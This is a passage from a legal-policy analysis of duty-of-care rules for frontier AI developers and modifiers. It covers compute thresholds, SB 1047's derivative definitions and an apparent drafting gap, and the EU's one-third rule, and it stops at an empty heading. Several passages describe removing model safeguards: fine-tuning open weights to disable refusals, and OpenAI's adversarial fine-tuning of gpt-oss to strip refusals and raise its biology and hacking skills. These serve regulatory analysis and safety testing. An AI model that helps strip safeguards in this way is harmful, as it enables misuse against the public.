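An official can also designate a particular model as covered by the law after examining what it can do. The EU AI Act allows this for models below the compute threshold. Designation responds most directly to better training methods because it can cover a model however little compute the developer used. But the official has to learn about the model first, and its developer would usually owe no statutory duty until then. Each decision also concerns one company, which has a strong incentive to contest it, and officials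 could use the power against a company they dislike. Published criteria, a written explanation and a right of appeal would reduce both risks.

A duty of care could combine several of these methods. The statute could keep the 10^26 threshold for all developers and add a 10^25 threshold for large ones. An agency could raise or lower either threshold by a factor of, say, three each year, and designate dangerous models that fall below both. Changes should apply only to future conduct, because a court cannot fairly punish a developer under the statute for careless decisions it made before the duty covered it.

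### When coverage should end

The three state laws do not specify when coverage ends. SB 53 applies to anyone who "has trained" a frontier model, so a company that once trained a model with more than 10^26 operations appears to remain a frontier developer however old that model becomes. Yet if the largest training runs keep growing fivefold a year from about 10^27 operations, in two years they will use 250 times as much compute as a model trained with 10^26.

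One reason to release old models from the duty is that they add less to the risk over time. If criminals can get better help from newer models, precautions on an old one may prevent little harm. Defenders also use newer models to find and fix the software flaws that an old model could exploit. Without an end date, developers would also have to keep paying for legal advice and monitoring for a growing number of old models.

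An old model can still do everything it could do when it was released. It may accept dangerous requests that newer models refuse, and its developer may have stopped watching for misuse. Biological defences also improve more slowly than software, so a model that can help make a pathogen may remain dangerous for many years. If a rule ended coverage whenever equally capable models were freely available, one developer's careless release could free other developers from the duty of care.

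A model should therefore stay covered unless its developer applies for and is granted release. The EU already lets the provider of a designated model ask the Commission to reassess it after six months. A US statute could let a developer apply for release once its model was, say, two years old and well behind the frontier. The developer would have to show that the model no longer added materially to the risk of catastrophic harm. Release should not affect liability for carelessness that took place while the duty applied.

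The requirements of reasonable care would change in the meantime. A company that still controls the weights of an old model can limit its use, shut it down or delete it. If the company has published the weights, a court should focus mainly on the decision to release them and judge it by what the company knew or should have discovered at the time. The same approach would suit old models newly covered by a lower threshold. Their developers would owe only the precautions they can still take, such as securing unreleased weights or warning users about a newly discovered danger.

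## Deciding whether the original developer or the modifier can better prevent harm

A threshold can bring an original developer under the duty of care, but others may then modify its model or build products on it. A drafter has to decide who owes the duty when one of those modifications or products contributes to a disaster. Lawyers and economists often start by asking who could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost, and they call that party the least-cost avoider. Placing the duty on that party gives the public the same protection for less money.

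Whether the developer or the modifier should take a precaution can depend on how many modifiers would have to take it. Suppose a model has a flaw that its developer could fix for $2 million, while each company building on the model could work around it for $20,000. If ten companies use the model, the workarounds cost $200,000 in total and are the better choice, but if 1,000 companies use it, they cost $20 million and the developer should fix the flaw.

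The comparison should leave out anyone who will ignore the law. A terrorist could easily prevent his own attack, but a duty of care will not deter him. The drafter has to identify which of the remaining parties can most easily prevent the harm, and for deliberate attacks that will often be the original developer.

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), which compares AI with nuclear power, reports that economic studies tend to find that developers can prevent harm at the lowest cost. Operators, who run the finished system, can do less to prevent harm as models become more autonomous or developers come to know more about the system than operators do. But a modifier often has more control than an operator, especially if it holds the weights. The research therefore supports a duty on original developers without ruling out one on modifiers.

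### Three ways to build on a model

| Situation | What the original developer can do | What the other party can do |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning through the original developer's own service | Vet customers, inspect training data, test the result, withdraw access | Choose safe training data, control the final use |
| Modification of open weights | Test the model and remove dangerous material before release | Test the modified model, add safeguards, decide whether to share it |
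| A product built around an unchanged model | Fix flaws in the model, warn product builders | Limit the product's tools, permissions and customers |

When a customer fine-tunes a model through the original developer's service, the original developer is usually better able to prevent harm, because it keeps the weights and can test every modified version in the same way. The customer may not notice a problem. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) describes a study in which training on ordinary, harmless data accidentally weakened models' safeguards. In another, researchers used OpenAI's service to make GPT-4 act on harmful instructions, and the service's checks did not catch this. The original developer should therefore have a duty to run competent checks, and a customer who hides the purpose of the training should be held responsible for hiding it.

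With open weights, an honest modifier is better placed than the original developer to prevent harm from its own changes. It knows what it changed and can test the result, while the original developer may never learn that the new version exists. A dishonest modifier will not try to prevent harm, so only the original developer can, and it has to act before it publishes the weights.

Responsibility divides more evenly when a company builds a product around an unchanged model. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a study of the EU's AI Act, finds that model providers generally have more technical expertise and resources, while the companies building on their models know more about how people will use the product. The original developer can stop a model from producing prohibited content more reliably than each product builder can, but only the builder decides whether to connect the model to a laboratory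 robot. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) adds that users understand their own purposes best but may not know about flaws found further up the chain. The original developer's duty should therefore include telling product builders about known flaws.

### Why duties on original developers are not enough

Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI consider what governments should do about modifiers, and they count anyone who adds software to direct a model's work as a modifier. There are probably thousands of modifiers. Microsoft's service for using and modifying OpenAI's models had about 1,000 customer organisations in early 2023 and more than 18,000 by the end of that year.

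Williams and colleagues explain that modifiers can add risk by weakening a model's safeguards or by making the model more capable. Modifiers may have a good reason to make a model more capable. For example, a security company might train a model to find software flaws so that the company can repair them, but a criminal could use the same skill to break in.

In March 2025 they found surprisingly few verified cases of modified models causing harm, perhaps because it is difficult to trace an injury to a modification. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) later reported in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, and that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. These harms are serious,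 but frontier laws address mass-casualty events, where the case still rests on what modified models could do.

Williams and colleagues expect governments will need to make original developers guard against risky modifications. These developers might have to test how modifications could make a model more dangerous, vet the people who want to make them, and leave a safety margin for likely improvements. Many developers already do some of this, and governments would have to supervise only a small number of companies.

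Such duties would still leave gaps:

- A regulator could not act directly against a modifier who had made a model dangerous.
- A large company could have a subsidiary do the fine-tuning that the law forbids the parent to do.
- Original developers cannot foresee every modification, and many of the controls are impractical for open weights.
- Developers might protect themselves by banning useful modifications or by keeping customers under close surveillance.

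Direct regulation of modifiers would close the first gap, but it would reach a large and varied group that includes many start-ups and individuals. Some would be unable to afford compliance, and some would lack the information about the original model that they needed to assess their own changes. Williams and colleagues therefore recommend beginning with voluntary guidance for everyone and binding duties for original developers. Governments should meanwhile investigate whether harms come from modified models, and regulate modifiers if enough of them do. The paper sketches a test for deciding which modifiers to include:

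1. Does the law already cover the original model?
2. Has the modifier knowingly changed the model's safeguards in a significant way?
3. If not, does the modifier have other reasons to believe that the change could create an unacceptable risk?

The scheme would apply if the answer to the first question and at least one of the other two was yes. Reasons for concern under the third question could include a warning from the original developer, a large improvement at tasks used in high-risk fields, or heavy use of computing power. The modifier would have to register with an authority and then show either that the change did not raise the risk to an unacceptable level or that the modifier had taken effective precautions, such as new safeguards.

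This test suits a duty of care better than it suits most regulatory schemes, because courts regularly decide what a defendant knew or had reason to believe. A drafter should add "or should have known" to the third question, since otherwise a modifier could avoid the duty by never testing its model. The first question has a larger drawback because it excludes anyone who turns a small model that the law does not cover into a dangerous one. Williams and colleagues accept that this could happen, but they wanted to reinforce the rules for original developers without extending them to more models.

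The paper also looks at how other industries handle modifications. In the US and the EU, a company that wants to alter a certified aircraft must obtain a supplemental certificate, which covers the new part and its effect on the rest of the aircraft. Regulators treat minor changes more lightly and may require a new certificate for an extensive redesign. Makers of generic drugs must show that their product is equivalent to the original. The law could similarly require a modifier to show that its model passes the same safety tests as the original. But aviation and drug regulators have already approved the original product, whereas the state frontier laws do not require anyone to approve a model. Under a duty of care, the original developer's own test results would have to serve as the standard for comparison, which is another reason to make developers share them.

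### What original developers can do before release

Casper and colleagues conclude that enough further training can undo the safeguards of any open-weight model, so defences can only make removing them more laborious. A careful developer therefore needs to find out before release what the model could do without its safeguards.

OpenAI did this before publishing its gpt-oss models in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company imitated a determined, technically skilled attacker with a computing budget of at least $1 million. Its researchers removed almost all refusals from the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, and trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. OpenAI did not release the altered versions.

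The extra training substantially improved the model's biology scores. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the altered model did slightly better than OpenAI's closed model o3 on one and worse on the others. On four tests from the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average. It hardly improved at hacking, and none of the models OpenAI tested could complete a simulated attack on a network without hints. OpenAI had already judged o3 below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model at that level could give novices meaningful help to create a known biological threat. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisory group concluded that the altered model was also below that level.

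Wallace and colleagues used fairly small training datasets and simple tools, so they acknowledge that a real attacker might do better. Even so, their study shows that a large company can easily afford to investigate foreseeable modifications before release. Few other developers seem to have done so, and Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such tests. SB 1047's comparison with similar companies' safety protocols would do little to encourage testing while hardly anyone tests. A drafter could solve this by naming the test in the statute.

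A duty that depended on each model's training compute might not have applied to this release, although one covering all of a large developer's models would have. OpenAI used 2.1 million hours on H100 chips to train gpt-oss-120b. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip, that is about 3 × 10^24 operations, roughly a thirtieth of the American threshold.

**Leaving dangerous material out of training.** If a model never learns dangerous material, a modifier has to teach it that material. The evidence that this works is mixed. OpenAI filtered hazardous biological material out of the gpt-oss training data, and Wallace and colleagues compared the result with o4-mini, a closed model whose biological data had not been reduced in the same way. The two performed similarly in biology, so the filtering had no obvious benefit. Other experiments that Casper and colleagues review did reduce models'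 knowledge of biological threats, and one filtering method used less than 1% of the compute needed for training. Filtering seems to work better for whole fields of technical knowledge than for general tendencies such as toxicity. It is also less useful if the model can look up the missing information.

The Chinese company Moonshot tried to reduce the hacking skills of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it launched in October 2026. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), nobody had set out to teach the model to hack, but it learned from security material in its general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both for the open-weight release and kept the ordinary programming tasks. It then tested whether the model could exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software. The released model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with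 the security material and tasks.

The cuts doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but it was still very capable at hacking. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports a score of 33.3% for the earlier Kimi K3. Without the cuts, the new model would have scored 57.2 points higher than K3, so removing the data took away only about a sixth of the improvement. Under a duty of care, Moonshot's effort would count in its favour, but a court would still have to ask whether it was reasonable to publish a model that scored 81%.

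A developer can offer a model through its own service before publishing the weights, which gives it time to discover misuse while it can still withdraw access. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. Between those dates, British and American government testers examined the model's hacking abilities (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Eleven days is enough to find some problems, but the delay protects people only if the developer is willing to postpone the release when testers find one.

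### Can open-weight developers answer for strangers' changes?

Open-weight developers object that a duty of care would make them responsible for the actions of strangers they cannot control. OpenAI notes that once gpt-oss is released, it can neither add protections to the model nor revoke access. The harm may also be hard to foresee, and foreseeability is normally a condition of liability. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) points out that general-purpose models put more distance between the developer's work and the eventual injury. If developers had to pay for every misuse, they might stop publishing weights, and the public would lose the benefits. Casper and colleagues note, for example, that the release of DeepSeek's R1 let independent researchers do safety work on a model close to the frontier.

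The developer still chose to release the model, and could make that choice with or without care. A duty of care would make it pay for harm from misuse only if a careful company would not have made that release. Attempts to remove a model's safeguards are foreseeable, since people have removed them from thousands of models. OpenAI itself holds that a rigorous assessment of an open-weight release should test the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model.

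This reply is convincing for dangers that a competent test would have revealed, but much weaker if a modifier spends tens of millions of dollars on new training and gives the model an ability it never had. The modifier is then the main source of the danger, and the original developer should not be liable merely because the modifier started with its model.

Open-weight developers can also argue that a release adds little risk if people can already get similar help elsewhere. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models and found that it added little to the biological abilities already available. Moonshot compared K3.1 Pro with closed models and argued that it still trailed some that had been public for at least three months. OpenAI's comparison is fairer because the developer of a closed model can cut off an attacker.

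Even a fair comparison can mislead when many developers use it. If ten successive releases are each 5% more dangerous than the one before, the tenth is 63% more dangerous than the model before the first. Wallace and colleagues give a similar warning and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well. A statute could let courts consider existing models without treating them as a complete defence.

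### How a shared duty would work

Neither party can prevent every harm, so a statute could give each a duty covering the parts it controls. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes dividing liability this way and argues that being named as the owner in a record doesn't make a company responsible for parts of a system it cannot control. The original developer would be responsible for testing the model, deciding how to release it and disclosing its known weaknesses. The modifier would be responsible for its changes, for testing their effects and for the uses it allows.

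A shared duty can fail when each party relies on the other. Suppose a laboratory publishes a model with good safeguards and advises modifiers to test it again after any fine-tuning. A start-up fine-tunes it on chemistry papers and assumes the laboratory's test results still apply. The fine-tuning weakens the safeguards, but nobody tests the new version, and each can say it reasonably expected the other to deal with the problem. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) finds a similar weakness in AI copyright rules, which spread duties along a chain of companies without consistently specifying what happens if one of them fails to act.

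A drafter can reduce this risk by assigning each task to one party unless the two agree otherwise in writing. For instance, the modifier would have to test any version it fine-tuned from open weights, and could rely on the original developer's results only for properties that its changes were unlikely to affect. The original developer would have to publish enough information to make those tests possible. If the original developer fine-tuned the model for a customer through its own service, it would have to do the testing instead.

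Joint liability would give both parties a reason to check on each other, because the state or a victim could recover the full damages from either. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023) recommends joint liability for developers and deployers of AI systems that keep changing in use, and recommends barring developers from using contracts to pass their obligation to downstream parties. But when someone adapts an open model for a particular purpose, the paper recommends holding that person liable first.

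The main drawback of joint liability is that a large laboratory might have to pay for a bankrupt start-up's carelessness, and might respond by refusing to let small companies modify its models. The statute could limit joint liability to parties that had each breached their own duty. The laboratory would then pay the start-up's share only if the laboratory had also been careless.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) uses a mathematical model to show that weak rules for modifiers alone can make the final product less safe than no rules at all. In the model, a general-purpose developer sets a level of safety, a specialist then adapts the technology, and the two share the revenue under a bargain they made beforehand. Weak rules for the specialist alone can reduce safety plausibly because the general-purpose developer does less when it knows the law will make the specialist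 do more. Suitable standards for both can improve safety and performance together. The result is theoretical and not based on observing real companies, but it is a good reason to keep a substantial duty on the original developer even when modifiers owe one too.

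## How SB 1047 divided the duty for copied and fine-tuned models

SB 1047 left most of the responsibility for modified models with the original developer. A modifier took on the duty of care only if it fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million doing so. Below that level, the original developer had to take reasonable care over other people's versions of its model. The wording is a useful starting point for drafters, but it contains an apparent mistake. Read literally, it leaves out the cheapest and most common fine-tunes.

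### Copies, modified copies and new models

In the version that the California Legislature sent to Governor Newsom, a "covered model derivative" was any of four kinds of copy of a covered model:

- an unmodified copy
- a copy that someone had changed after training by means other than fine-tuning
- a copy that someone had fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million
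- a copy that someone had combined with other software

The bill defined fine-tuning as adjusting a model's weights by exposing it to additional data. That covers ordinary further training and probably reinforcement learning. It does not cover editing the weights directly, for example by averaging them with another model's weights. A copy edited this way therefore counts as modified by other means, as does a copy connected to new tools.

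Fine-tuning that exceeded both the compute and the cost threshold produced a new covered model instead of a derivative. The bill defined a developer as a person who performs the "initial training" of a covered model, and it counted fine-tuning on this scale as initial training. The modifier therefore became the new model's developer and had the same duties as a laboratory training a model from scratch. Before fine-tuning, it would have needed a safety protocol, security measures and a way to shut the model down.

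The original developer would have kept some responsibility after this transfer. Its protocol would have had to address the possibility that someone would use its model to create another covered model in a way that could enable a critical harm. It would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent its model from "materially enabling" such a harm, which could happen through someone else's version. The Attorney General could therefore have had a case against both a laboratory that carelessly published a model and a company that spent $60 million making it more dangerous.

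Anyone who modified a model but stayed below the threshold would have owed no duty of care under the bill. The sponsors' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* explains that only developers and operators of computing clusters had obligations, apart from a rule against retaliation by developers' contractors. The law firm Gibson Dunn's briefing *Regulating the Future* (2024) also notes that the bill did not apply to companies that merely used covered models. A start-up that spent $1 million removing a model's safeguards would have been subject only to ordinary negligence law.

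### Duties over copies the developer does not control

Some of the original developer's duties extended to every derivative, while others applied only to derivatives "controlled by the developer".

| Duty of the original developer | Derivatives it covered |
|---|---|
| Take reasonable care to avoid producing a model or derivative that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | All |
| Plan tests of whether derivatives pose such a risk, and of what modifications could do | All |
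| Take reasonable care to put safeguards in place before using or releasing the model | All |
| Take reasonable care to make harmful actions traceable to the model or derivative responsible | All |
| Not use or release a model or derivative if there is an unreasonable risk of critical harm | All |
| Protect against theft, misuse and unsafe modification | Only those it controls |
| Be able to shut the derivative down | Only those it controls |
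| Report safety incidents within 72 hours | Only those it controls |

This division suits open-weight models, because the duties covering all derivatives mostly concern decisions the developer makes before release. The sponsors' summary confirms that the shutdown requirement did not apply to released copies held by other people.

The ban on risky releases was harder to interpret because it did not mention care. A developer might test a model thoroughly and release it with a danger that nobody could have found. The developer would have a good defence under the care provisions, but the state could still argue that the risk was unreasonable. The bill's list of factors for judging a developer's conduct applied to "reasonable care" but not to "unreasonable risk". A drafter who wants a pure negligence standard should limit the ban to risks that the developer knew about or should have discovered.

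The bill did not define control either. A developer plainly controls a customer's fine-tuned version that runs on the developer's servers, but not a copy that someone has downloaded. Its control over a model it licenses to a cloud company is less clear, because it may have a contractual right to withdraw the model but no technical means of doing so. A statute could treat either the right or the means as control, and require the developer to use whichever it has.

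### Harms that did not count

The bill further limited the original developer's responsibility by excluding some harms from its definition of critical harm. One exclusion concerned covered models that someone had combined with other programs or models. The resulting harm did not count if the covered model had made no material difference to what those programs could do to bring it about. For example, if a criminal used a covered model to translate the menus of a hacking program that already worked, the model's developer would not be responsible for the attack. The exclusion would not apply if the model had found the security flaw that the program exploited.

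The bill also excluded harms that the developer's "creation, storage, use, or release" of a model or derivative did not cause or materially enable. Nathan Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* gives the reasoning of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a co-sponsor of the bill. If a malicious person modifies a safe model into a dangerous one, but could just as easily have built the dangerous one from scratch, the original developer has not materially enabled the harm.

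The sponsors' summary adds that judges would often ask whether the harm would have happened anyway. If three laboratories each publish an equally capable model and a terrorist fine-tunes one, its developer could respond that the terrorist would otherwise have used one of the other two. Any of the three could argue this, so the test would give none of them a reason to be careful. But the words "materially enabled" do not require this result, because a court could find that the chosen model gave real help even if others were available.

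### Three fine-tunes under the text

The thresholds are easier to compare in dollars. At $2 an hour for a chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the compute threshold for fine-tuning costs:

3 × 10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 7.5 × 10^10 chip-seconds ≈ 20.8 million chip-hours ≈ $42 million

At the same price, $10 million buys 5 million chip-hours, or about 7.2 × 10^24 operations. The table shows how the literal wording applies to three companies that each fine-tune a copy of the same covered model.

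| Cost of fine-tuning | Operations | Status of the result | Who owes the duties for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 3.6 × 10^22 | Neither a derivative nor a new covered model | Nobody directly |
| $15 million | 1.1 × 10^25 | Derivative | Original developer |
| $60 million | 4.3 × 10^25 | New covered model | Modifier |

The company that spends $60 million passes both thresholds and becomes a developer. The company that spends $15 million passes the cost threshold but uses only about a third of the required compute, so the original developer remains responsible for the modified version. The sponsors emphasise in their documents that nobody spending less than $10 million could become a developer, but at these prices a modifier would have had to spend about $42 million.

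Because of the mistake, the $50,000 fine-tune is not a derivative, since a fine-tuned copy qualifies only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. It is also far too small to be a new covered model. The original developer would be responsible for an untouched copy and for a $15 million fine-tune, but not for the $50,000 one, even though cheap fine-tuning is enough to remove a model's refusals. Even an attack with a $1 million computing budget, like the one OpenAI simulated before it released gpt-oss, would fall into this gap. If someone removed the refusals by editing the weights directly, the result would be a derivative regardless of cost.

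### How the provisions changed during 2024

Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill on February 7, 2024. In the spring versions, the original developer was responsible for nearly everything that other people made from its model. The California Legislature's April 8 text defined derivatives to include any modified or unmodified copy of a model and any combination of a model with other software. It excluded only "entirely independently trained" models. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024), which analyses the March 20 version, the original developer also had to place reasonable requirements on people who made derivatives. Further training would not have moved the main duties to a modifier, even if the modifier had used ten times the original developer's compute.

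MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* describes derivative models as a sticking point. Under the California Legislature's June 5 text, a model stopped being a derivative once fine-tuning it used more than 25% of its original training compute. The threshold therefore rose in proportion, from 2.5 × 10^25 operations for a model trained with 10^26 to 2.5 × 10^26 for one trained with 10^27.

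A modifier could apply this test only if it knew how much compute the original developer had used. The June 5 text therefore required original developers that allowed fine-tuning to share enough information for modifiers to work out whether they had crossed the threshold. *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, by the blogger thezvi, describes this as disclosing the original compute "so we can divide by four". The same amendments narrowed the shutdown requirement from copies held by "a person", the April wording, which opponents could read as anyone, to copies held by the original developer or the operator of a computing cluster.

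Later in June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) replaced the 25% test with a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations and introduced a new definition of developer. Modifiers could now find the threshold without knowing the original model's training compute. But a fixed threshold is a smaller share of the original compute for larger models, falling from 30% for a model trained with 10^26 operations to 3% for one trained with 10^27. Modifiers of the largest models would therefore have taken on the duty after relatively smaller changes.

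The committee also closed a loophole that could have let a developer copy its own model, unaltered, onto different hardware and treat the copy as exempt from most requirements. The earlier text exempted derivatives without specifying that they had to belong to someone else. The committee introduced the term "covered model derivative" and made developers responsible for both covered models and derivatives.

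The old definition of a developer included anyone who created, owned or otherwise had responsibility for a model, but it excluded computing clusters, application developers and several other groups. The committee asked whether OpenAI could have escaped the law by buying a cluster and using it only to train its own model. The new definition depended on who trained the model, since that person was in a position to comply.

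The California Chamber of Commerce had complained that developers might have to build shutdown controls into models they wanted to release openly, and might be liable for uses they could not control. The committee responded by limiting the shutdown requirement to derivatives under the developer's control, but it did not limit the duty to guard against unreasonable risk in the same way.

The committee was not sure that any original developer could guarantee a model's safety up to the committee's own threshold of nearly a third of the original compute, and it wanted a state body to be able to update that threshold. Leaked and possibly unreliable figures suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens. OpenAI had said that a model's behaviour starts to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, which the committee put at roughly 200,000 tokens, or one 65-millionth of GPT-4's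 training data. A change in behaviour need not be dangerous, but the comparison shows how much a modifier could do before reaching the threshold.

The August amendments added a cost floor and changed the standard of care. FastDemocracy's record of the bill shows that an Assembly committee approved another set of changes on August 15, and the Assembly amended the text on August 19 and 22. The bill had required "reasonable assurance" that a model would not pose an unreasonable risk. Calvin explains that the sponsors changed this to "reasonable care" because models can behave unexpectedly and nobody can foresee every harm. The change also made the high fine-tuning threshold easier to defend, because an original developer now had to take only the precautions that a careful developer would, rather than give assurance about every modification up to 3 × 10^25 operations.

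The August amendments added the $10 million floor to protect people who fine-tuned open models on a smaller scale. They also addressed the fact that someone who downloads an open model may not know how much fine-tuning others have already done. Calvin says that anyone who modified a model would have had obligations only if they did the full threshold amount of fine-tuning themselves.

### How a court might have read the gap

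The gap for cheap fine-tunes seems to have opened in August. In July, Foley & Lardner's law firm article *California Dreamin'* (2024) described derivatives as including all copies fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10^25 operations, with no minimum cost. By August 22, the California Legislature's text required a cost of more than $10 million for both a new covered model and a fine-tuned derivative.

The cost condition makes sense for new covered models, because it protects small modifiers from becoming developers. It gives modifiers no extra protection in the definition of a derivative, since a person who makes a derivative owes nothing under the bill. Read literally, it only narrows the original developer's responsibility there. Calvin's account of the amendments mentions no such aim, so a drafter most likely copied the condition from one definition into the other.

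Commentators described the result in incompatible ways. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Legislature Passes Bills Regulating AI* (2024) repeats the literal wording, under which a cheap fine-tune is not a derivative. Covington's *California Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2024) states that a fine-tuned derivative needed at least 3 × 10^25 operations and more than $10 million, which is the test for a new covered model. The sponsors' summary defines a derivative as a copy or modified version of a covered model. In *Guide to SB 1047*, thezvi concludes that the original developer stayed responsible for fine-tunes that cost less than $10 million or used less than the threshold compute.

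Because Newsom vetoed the bill, no court will settle the question. A defendant would have relied on the literal text and argued that judges should not stretch a definition to expose someone to large civil penalties. It might also have cited the Assembly committee's doubts about whether original developers could be held responsible for other people's fine-tuning. But those doubts were about very large fine-tunes, and the literal text keeps the original developer responsible for many of those while releasing it from responsibility for small ones.

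The state would reply that the literal reading has no sensible purpose, and that the bill told courts to interpret it liberally. It could also argue that the part of the definition on fine-tuned copies would have covered nothing if the state agency had lowered the compute threshold. At 5 × 10^24 operations, which cost about $7 million in the example, no fine-tuned copy could have stayed within the compute limit and cost more than $10 million.

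California courts sometimes correct a clear drafting error. In *People v. Skinner* (1985), the state's Supreme Court read "and" as "or" in a voter-approved test of legal insanity because it concluded that the measure was meant to restore an older test. A court would probably have read SB 1047 as the sponsors did and treated cheap fine-tunes as derivatives.

Even on the literal reading, the original developer would have kept some responsibility for cheap fine-tunes. It had to assess in its protocol the risks of "post-training modifications", a term that included fine-tuning at any price. It also had to take reasonable care to prevent its own model from materially enabling a critical harm, and publishing weights that a criminal could cheaply adapt might enable one. Most people who use a fine-tuned model also combine it with other software, which makes the copy a derivative however much the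 fine-tuning cost. A defendant could answer that the more specific rule about fine-tuning should prevail.

### Repairing the wording

A simpler definition would avoid the argument by counting any copy of a covered model, modified or not, as a derivative unless it is itself a new covered model. Every fine-tuned version would then be either a derivative or a new covered model.

This would also close a second gap, for fine-tuning that uses a lot of compute but costs little. Under SB 1047, a run of 4 × 10^25 operations that cost $9 million was too cheap to create a new covered model and too large to create a derivative. With chips that perform 4 × 10^14 operations a second, reaching the compute threshold for less than $10 million would require a price below 48 cents per chip-hour. With newer chips that perform 9 × 10^14, a price below $1.08 would be enough, so the gap would have mattered more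 as computing became cheaper.

The statute should also specify how to treat companies that fine-tune the same model in succession. If one company fine-tunes an open model with 2 × 10^25 operations and publishes the result, and a second company adds another 2 × 10^25, neither is a developer on Calvin's account, because neither reached the threshold alone. But if a court added their work together, the total of 4 × 10^25 operations would be too many for a derivative, and the final model would be a new covered model with no developer. Counting each company's work separately solves this problem, because the model stays a derivative and the original developer keeps its duty.

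Separate counting could encourage companies to divide a large fine-tune among themselves. Calvin expected ordinary common-law rules to prevent this. The bill also addressed it more directly by defining a "person" to include a group of persons "acting in concert". Companies that planned the work together would therefore count as one developer, but those that built on each other's models without coordinating would not.

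None of these repairs helps if the original model was just below the general threshold. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations was not a covered model, so copies of it were not derivatives and the special rule for fine-tuning did not apply. Another company could add 3 × 10^25 operations and produce a model totaling 1.2 × 10^26, although neither company alone had used more than 10^26. SB 1047 did not specify whether to combine the two amounts or, if so, which company had performed the "initial training". A drafter could specify that the amounts be combined and treat as the developer whichever company takes the total past the threshold.

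## Other tests for when a modifier takes on the duty

SB 1047 would have made a modifier responsible after a fixed amount of fine-tuning, 3 × 10^25 operations. A statute could instead compare the modifier's compute with the original developer's, add the two together, or disregard compute and base responsibility on whether the modification made the model more dangerous. The choice matters most for companies that heavily train an existing open-weight model, because one test can make them fully responsible for the result while another leaves them with no duties.

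### The EU's one-third rule

The EU AI Act puts its obligations for general-purpose models on the "provider", meaning whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and markets it under their own name. The Act does not specify when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), it becomes one only if its changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission takes the use of more than a third of the original model's training compute as a sign of such a change. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will follow them when it enforces the Act.

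The Commission chose a proportion because training a model on a given amount of new data takes more compute when the model has more parameters. A fixed limit would let the modifier of a small model use far more data than the modifier of a large one. But a proportion also lets the modifier of a very large model use a lot of compute without becoming a provider. If a developer publishes a model that took 10^26 operations to train, a modifier can add almost 3.3 × 10^25 more, which is about $46 million of training at $2 an hour for an H100. The June version of SB 1047, with its limit of 25%, had the same weakness.

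The Commission also argues that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the model's systemic risk. This reasoning applies well to a duty of care, which also depends on foreseeability.

If a modifier can't reasonably be expected to know how much compute the original model took, and can't estimate it, the Commission uses the AI Act's own thresholds instead. The limit becomes a third of 10^25 operations (about 3.3 × 10^24) if the original model poses systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 (about 3.3 × 10^22) for any other general-purpose model. These limits can be far stricter than a limit based on the actual figure. For an original model that took 9 × 10^24 operations and does not pose systemic risk, a third of the actual figure is 3 × 10^24, about 90 times the fallback limit. A developer that withholds the figure could therefore make its modifiers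 responsible at a much lower level of compute. A legislature that borrows the rule should require original developers to disclose the figure.

A modifier that becomes the provider of an ordinary general-purpose model has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes this limit as if it applied to every large modification, but under the guidelines the modifier takes on all the obligations of a systemic-risk provider when the original model poses systemic risk. A duty of care should also apply to the whole modified model. New chemistry data that is harmless in a weak model may be dangerous in a strong one, so a modifier that considered only its own additions could miss the danger.

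According to Hacker and Holweg in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, the Commission's April 2025 draft would also have made a modifier the provider of a systemic-risk model if its compute and the original developer's together crossed 10^25 operations for the first time. They supported this test because it stopped companies from avoiding the rules by dividing up development. The final guidelines omit it. Suppose the original model took 8 × 10^24 operations and a modifier adds 2.2 × 10^24. The total, 1.02 × 10^25, is above the systemic-risk threshold, but the modifier used only 27.5% as much compute as the original developer. Unless the Commission can show a significant change in some other way, nobody owes the systemic-risk duties for the new model.

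The one-third rule seems not to have changed since then. The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, but Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) lists no change for modifiers. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that a later FAQ from the EU's AI Office connects a modifier's obligations to its control over the resulting system as well as to the extent of its changes.

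### Inherited compute under the state laws

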